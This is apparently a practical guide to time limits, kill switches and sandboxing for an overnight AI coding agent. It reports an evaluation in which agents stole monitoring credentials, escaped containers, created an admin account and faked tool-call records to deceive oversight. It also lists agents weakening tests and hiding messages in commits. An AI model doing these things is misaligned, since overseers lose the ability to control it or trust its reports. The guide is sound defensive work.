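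Disposable environments contain most of what time and compute budgets do not. The host creates a new virtual machine for each job, and the mirror starts each job with a clean cache that the agent can't write to directly. The job still leaves behind a pushed branch, the logs, and whatever the model provider stores. The developer should list these before the run so that they can be checked afterwards.

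### Stop orders that come late

A deadline works only if something enforces it. OpenAI's staff decided against a stop in June, and an automatic shutdown failed in September. Staff did respond on July 19, but they began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also gained full control of an underlying server and created an administrator account on the mirror.

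OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By July 23 it had reports that every job using that family of research models had shut down, but it later found another version with little traffic and shut it down on July 29. Anyone responsible for stopping agents needs an up-to-date list of what is running and which credentials each job holds.

OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by job, agent type or task, and end them if the people on call don't answer. A small company can get a similar effect with a lease that lets the overnight job run for 15 minutes at a time. The host renews the lease only if the proxy, DNS resolver and log collector are all working, so the job also stops if the renewal program crashes.

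The timer and the stop command must be outside the agent's machine. In July, agents learned to fake the results of their tool calls. In the most advanced version, they broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so the record showed one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found faked calls in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. Once an agent has done this, a limit on tool calls can't be trusted, because the agent controls the program that reports them.

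The company should rehearse a stop during a real job, without warning the people on call. The useful measurements are how long after the alarm the last process ends and how long after it the last credential stops working. The rehearsal should also include a case in which nobody answers the alarm.

### Work interrupted halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a change can cause damage. If an agent is stopped after updating half of a company's servers, the updated servers may not work with the others. Before the agent starts a step that can't safely be interrupted, the harness should check that enough time remains for the longest the step could take, plus the time needed to reverse it.

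A cutoff can leave it unclear whether the agent's last action took effect. If the host cuts the connection just as the overnight agent pushes its branch, the git server may have accepted the branch even though the agent never received the reply. Retrying is harmless when the agent pushes the same commit again, but harmful when it repeats a payment.

Zhang's runtime handles this by recording each outside action before sending it. If the runtime crashes before receiving the result, it marks the result as unknown. After a restart, it doesn't treat the action as failed or repeat it blindly. If the outside service supports receipts, the runtime can request one; otherwise the result stays unknown. Zhang doesn't claim that the runtime can undo irreversible actions.

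Restoring an agent from a saved copy causes a related problem, because the agent may repeat something it no longer remembers doing. When a container reset in July, its agent's memory went back to an earlier point, but any messages it had sent stayed on the board. The developer should therefore give a restarted agent a list of its completed outside actions, taken from the host's log.

On the overnight job, the host compares the latest commit on the git server with the one in its copy of the repository. If they differ, it keeps both and notifies the developer. The half-changed test database doesn't matter, because the host deletes it with the virtual machine.

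### Why the same hour permits more as models improve

METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites METR estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

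METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

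These time horizons indicate which tasks a model can complete, not how long it takes to complete them. A task that takes a person twelve hours might take a model one hour or ten, so a time horizon does not convert directly into a time budget. The model's speed determines how many of these tasks fit into an hour.

Speed is improving too. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If the scores represent success rates, Astra completes about 1.1 tasks an hour and Sol about 0.5. An operator who switched from Sol to Astra and kept a one-hour limit would allow about twice as much work, whether or not it was wanted.

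Progress is slower on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This slower progress should not reassure someone setting limits much, because an agent can check for itself whether a password works or an attack has succeeded.

After changing models, the company should measure how long its usual jobs take and lower the time limits if the new model is faster. Otherwise, successful runs will finish early and only stuck runs will use the extra time.

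### What could still go wrong on the overnight job

The overnight job now has all four limits, plus an expiring token, a disposable machine and a tested stop. The table lists harms that could still occur even if all of these work.

| What happens | Why the limits allow it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent weakens a test so that an upgrade appears to work | It has to edit code and tests, and the change takes seconds | Rerunning the original tests outside the agent's control |
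| The agent hides a password or message in the branch | The git server accepts its commits | Keeping real secrets out of the sandbox, and reviewing the changes |
| The model provider stores private code | The model needs the code to do the work | The company's contract with the provider |
| The agent attacks the mirror through an unknown flaw | It needs the mirror to download packages | The separate firewall and the mirror's logs |
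| A new release contains malicious code | It arrives as an ordinary package from a permitted source | Delaying new releases, and limiting the machines that later run them |

The last case could do serious harm even if the agent makes no mistake. Suppose an attacker takes over one of the forty packages in the afternoon and publishes a new release. At 1:40 a.m. the agent installs it, and the release's build script searches the virtual machine for passwords. The script finds none, and the proxy blocks its connection to the attacker. The tests pass, so the agent commits the package's new version number and pushes the branch.

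The host switches off the machine on schedule at 6:15 a.m. The developer then reads the changes, sees a routine upgrade and merges it. At noon the company's production server installs the same release. That server has the customer database password in its environment and an open connection to the internet.

The company can reduce this risk by having the mirror hold back new releases for a week, which gives other people time to discover a malicious one. The delay would need an exception for urgent security fixes. The production server also needs its own egress allowlist, because the package will run there long after the agent has stopped.
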